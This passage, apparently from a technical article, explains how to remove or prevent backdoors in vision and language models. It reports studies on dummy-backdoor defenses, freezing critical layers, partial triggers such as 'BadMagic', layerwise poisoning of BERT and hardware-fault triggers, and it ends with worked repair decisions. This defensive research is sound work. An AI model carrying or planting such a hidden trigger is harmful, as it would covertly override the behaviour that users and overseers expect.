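| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

The middle column matters because the ASR counts any answer that isn't a refusal, so a model that had only learned to refuse more often would also score well. Ordinary training on refusals had much less effect. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same on Llama but fell on Mistral, from 4.6 to 4.0 out of 10 for the random string. The defender has to know what the backdoor is for, and a dummy backdoor with a different purpose did not reliably remove the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues didn't limit the fine-tuning to the layers where the triggers' effects converge, although their measurements suggest which layers to try.

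Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, made the most direct comparison of layers, though for preventing a backdoor rather than removing one. They looked for layers where a model's representations change sharply, using the average CKA between a layer and its $k$ neighbors on each side:

$$\delta^\ell = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{j=-k,\; j\ne 0}^{k} \mathrm{CKA}\left(X^{(\ell)}, X^{(\ell+j)}\right)$$

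A low value means a sharp change. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, these changes were concentrated between layers 8 and 14. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on poisoned data while freezing either the five layers with the lowest values or the five with the highest:

| Model | ASR, no layers frozen (%) | ASR, five highest frozen (%) | ASR, five lowest frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
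| Llama 2 7B | 35.0 | 17.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 22.0 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3 mini | 74.3 | 51.7 | 42.7 |

The choice of layers mattered in all three models, but these layers are not specific to backdoors. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained only those five layers on ordinary tasks, and the model learned nearly as well as with full training and better than when only the other five were trained. Freezing them probably slows all learning, including learning the backdoor. Freezing every layer would prevent the backdoor, but the model would learn nothing. Comparing the ASRs at the same loss on a useful task would show whether the defender gains anything beyond slower training.

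### Repairs that only look successful

A repair can lower the ASR by damaging the model. In Iwahana and colleagues' comparison, the BEEAR defense reduced the random-string backdoor's ASR to 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. In the study of critical neurons, weakening the selected neurons too much also produced a very low ASR, but coding and conversation scores collapsed.

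The damage can be harder to see in an image classifier. If a repair stops the network from ever choosing the attacker's label, the attack success rate drops to zero, but with 100 equally common classes, overall clean accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. The defender should therefore check accuracy on the target class separately and count how many triggered images the network assigns their original labels.

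A repair can also disable the exact trigger but leave variants of it working. In the study of critical neurons, the full trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of test requests to a backdoored Llama 2 model, "Magic" on 36% and "Bad" on 34%. Strings the attacker never used can also have some of the trigger's effect. One of Iwahana and colleagues' models had learned a random string as its trigger, but inserting "BadMagic" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 5% to 33%. A defender should test parts, reorderings and paraphrases of the trigger before and after the repair. They should also test these variants on a clean model, particularly strings found by optimization, because some may work as ordinary jailbreaks without any backdoor.

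A repaired network may still detect the trigger without acting on it. After the critical-neuron repair, the model refused triggered requests, but their activations still differed from those of other harmful requests in the middle layers and converged with them only near the end of the network. A clean network also represents a white square or a Latin phrase, so this difference is not necessarily a fault. It becomes a concern if a probe separates triggered from clean inputs much better in the repaired network than in a clean one, or if the backdoor returns after brief retraining.

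### Attackers can influence the depth

An attacker who controls training can influence which layers a backdoor depends on, so a defender can't assume they are the layers where earlier studies found one. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* showed this for the early layers of BERT. After the model was fine-tuned on clean film reviews, the trigger still flipped 56.5% of labels, compared with 12.0% for an ordinary backdoor. A repair limited to the top layers would be a poor choice against such an attack.

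A backdoor's trigger can also lie outside the input. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, studied networks whose trigger is a disturbance in their internal feature maps, caused by interfering with the hardware. Searching for a suspicious input pattern or comparing clean and triggered inputs would miss this kind of backdoor. According to Hommes and colleagues, adapted defenses can work but require strong assumptions about the hardware fault.

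### Worked decision for a patch in a vision transformer

Suppose a 12-block vision transformer with 100 classes labels any image containing a known white square as "airplane". The defender has a few thousand clean images and a clean network with the same architecture to use as a control. Before changing anything, the defender measures:

- clean accuracy, overall and for airplanes alone
- the ASR on images of other classes, with the square in its usual place, moved, recolored and partly covered
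- how well probes detect the square at its own tile and at [CLS], in both networks
- the block at which steering [CLS] begins to produce "airplane"

If steering begins to work at block 10, the last three blocks are an obvious place to try a small repair. The defender makes three copies of the network and repairs each differently, then briefly retrains each repaired copy on a few triggered images with the attacker's label. All the numbers here are invented:

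| Repair | Clean accuracy (%) | Airplane accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Original label restored (%) | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 85 | 98 | 1 | – |
| Remove the backdoor direction in blocks 10 to 12 | 81 | 20 | 2 | 77 | 70 |
| Remove it in every block | 81 | 82 | 4 | 76 | 55 |
| Train all blocks on triggered images with correct labels | 81 | 84 | 1 | 80 | 3 |

The same retraining gives the clean network an ASR of 4%. The repair to the last three blocks does well on ASR and overall accuracy, but the network has almost stopped recognizing airplanes. Removing the direction everywhere avoids this and takes no training, so it would be a reasonable temporary fix. The defender should choose the last repair, because it is the only one that still works after retraining.

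Min and colleagues' results also favor that repair, but they come from convolutional networks, so a defender with a transformer still has to run the retraining test. Afterward, the defender repeats all the initial measurements. A probe at the square's tile may still succeed, as it would in a clean network, but the score of a probe at [CLS] should fall to about the clean network's level.

### Worked decision for a phrase in a language model

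Now suppose a 32-layer language model switches from English to French after a known three-word phrase, and the defender has no clean version of it. The measurements to take before the repair are:

- how often the model switches after the phrase, its parts, its reorderings and a fake phrase of the same length
- its loss on ordinary English and ordinary French, and how well it follows requests to write in French
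- the layers at which patching the real phrase's activations into a run with the fake phrase restores the switch
- the layers at which removing the difference between the two phrases stops it

If the model resembles Gaperon, the first few layers will assemble the trigger signal and the last layer will convert it into French output. Both are bad places to intervene because they also process ordinary text. The best candidate for a small repair is a single direction in the middle layers. The alternative is to fine-tune every layer on passages that contain the trigger phrase, in every word order that activates the backdoor, and continue in English. The training data should also include ordinary French, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid the language.

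After each repair, the defender repeats the measurements and then tries to bring the backdoor back. A defender who has no clean model can use a new phrase as the control, retraining one copy of the repaired model on a few examples of the old phrase and another copy on the same number of examples of a new phrase of the same length. If the model learns the old phrase much faster than the new one, part of the backdoor has survived. The middle-layer repair is the better choice only if it passes this test as well as full fine-tuning does and preserves more of the model's French.

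If the defender knows that some phrase causes the switch but not which one, they can't make most of these measurements. The dummy-backdoor defense is the best supported of these options in that case, because it requires knowing only what the backdoor does. The defender would plant a known phrase that also switches the model to French, then train the model to ignore it. Iwahana and colleagues tested the defense on backdoors involving harmful answers, insults and mathematical reasoning, but not a change of language, so a defender should first try it on a model where they planted the original language-switching phrase themselves.
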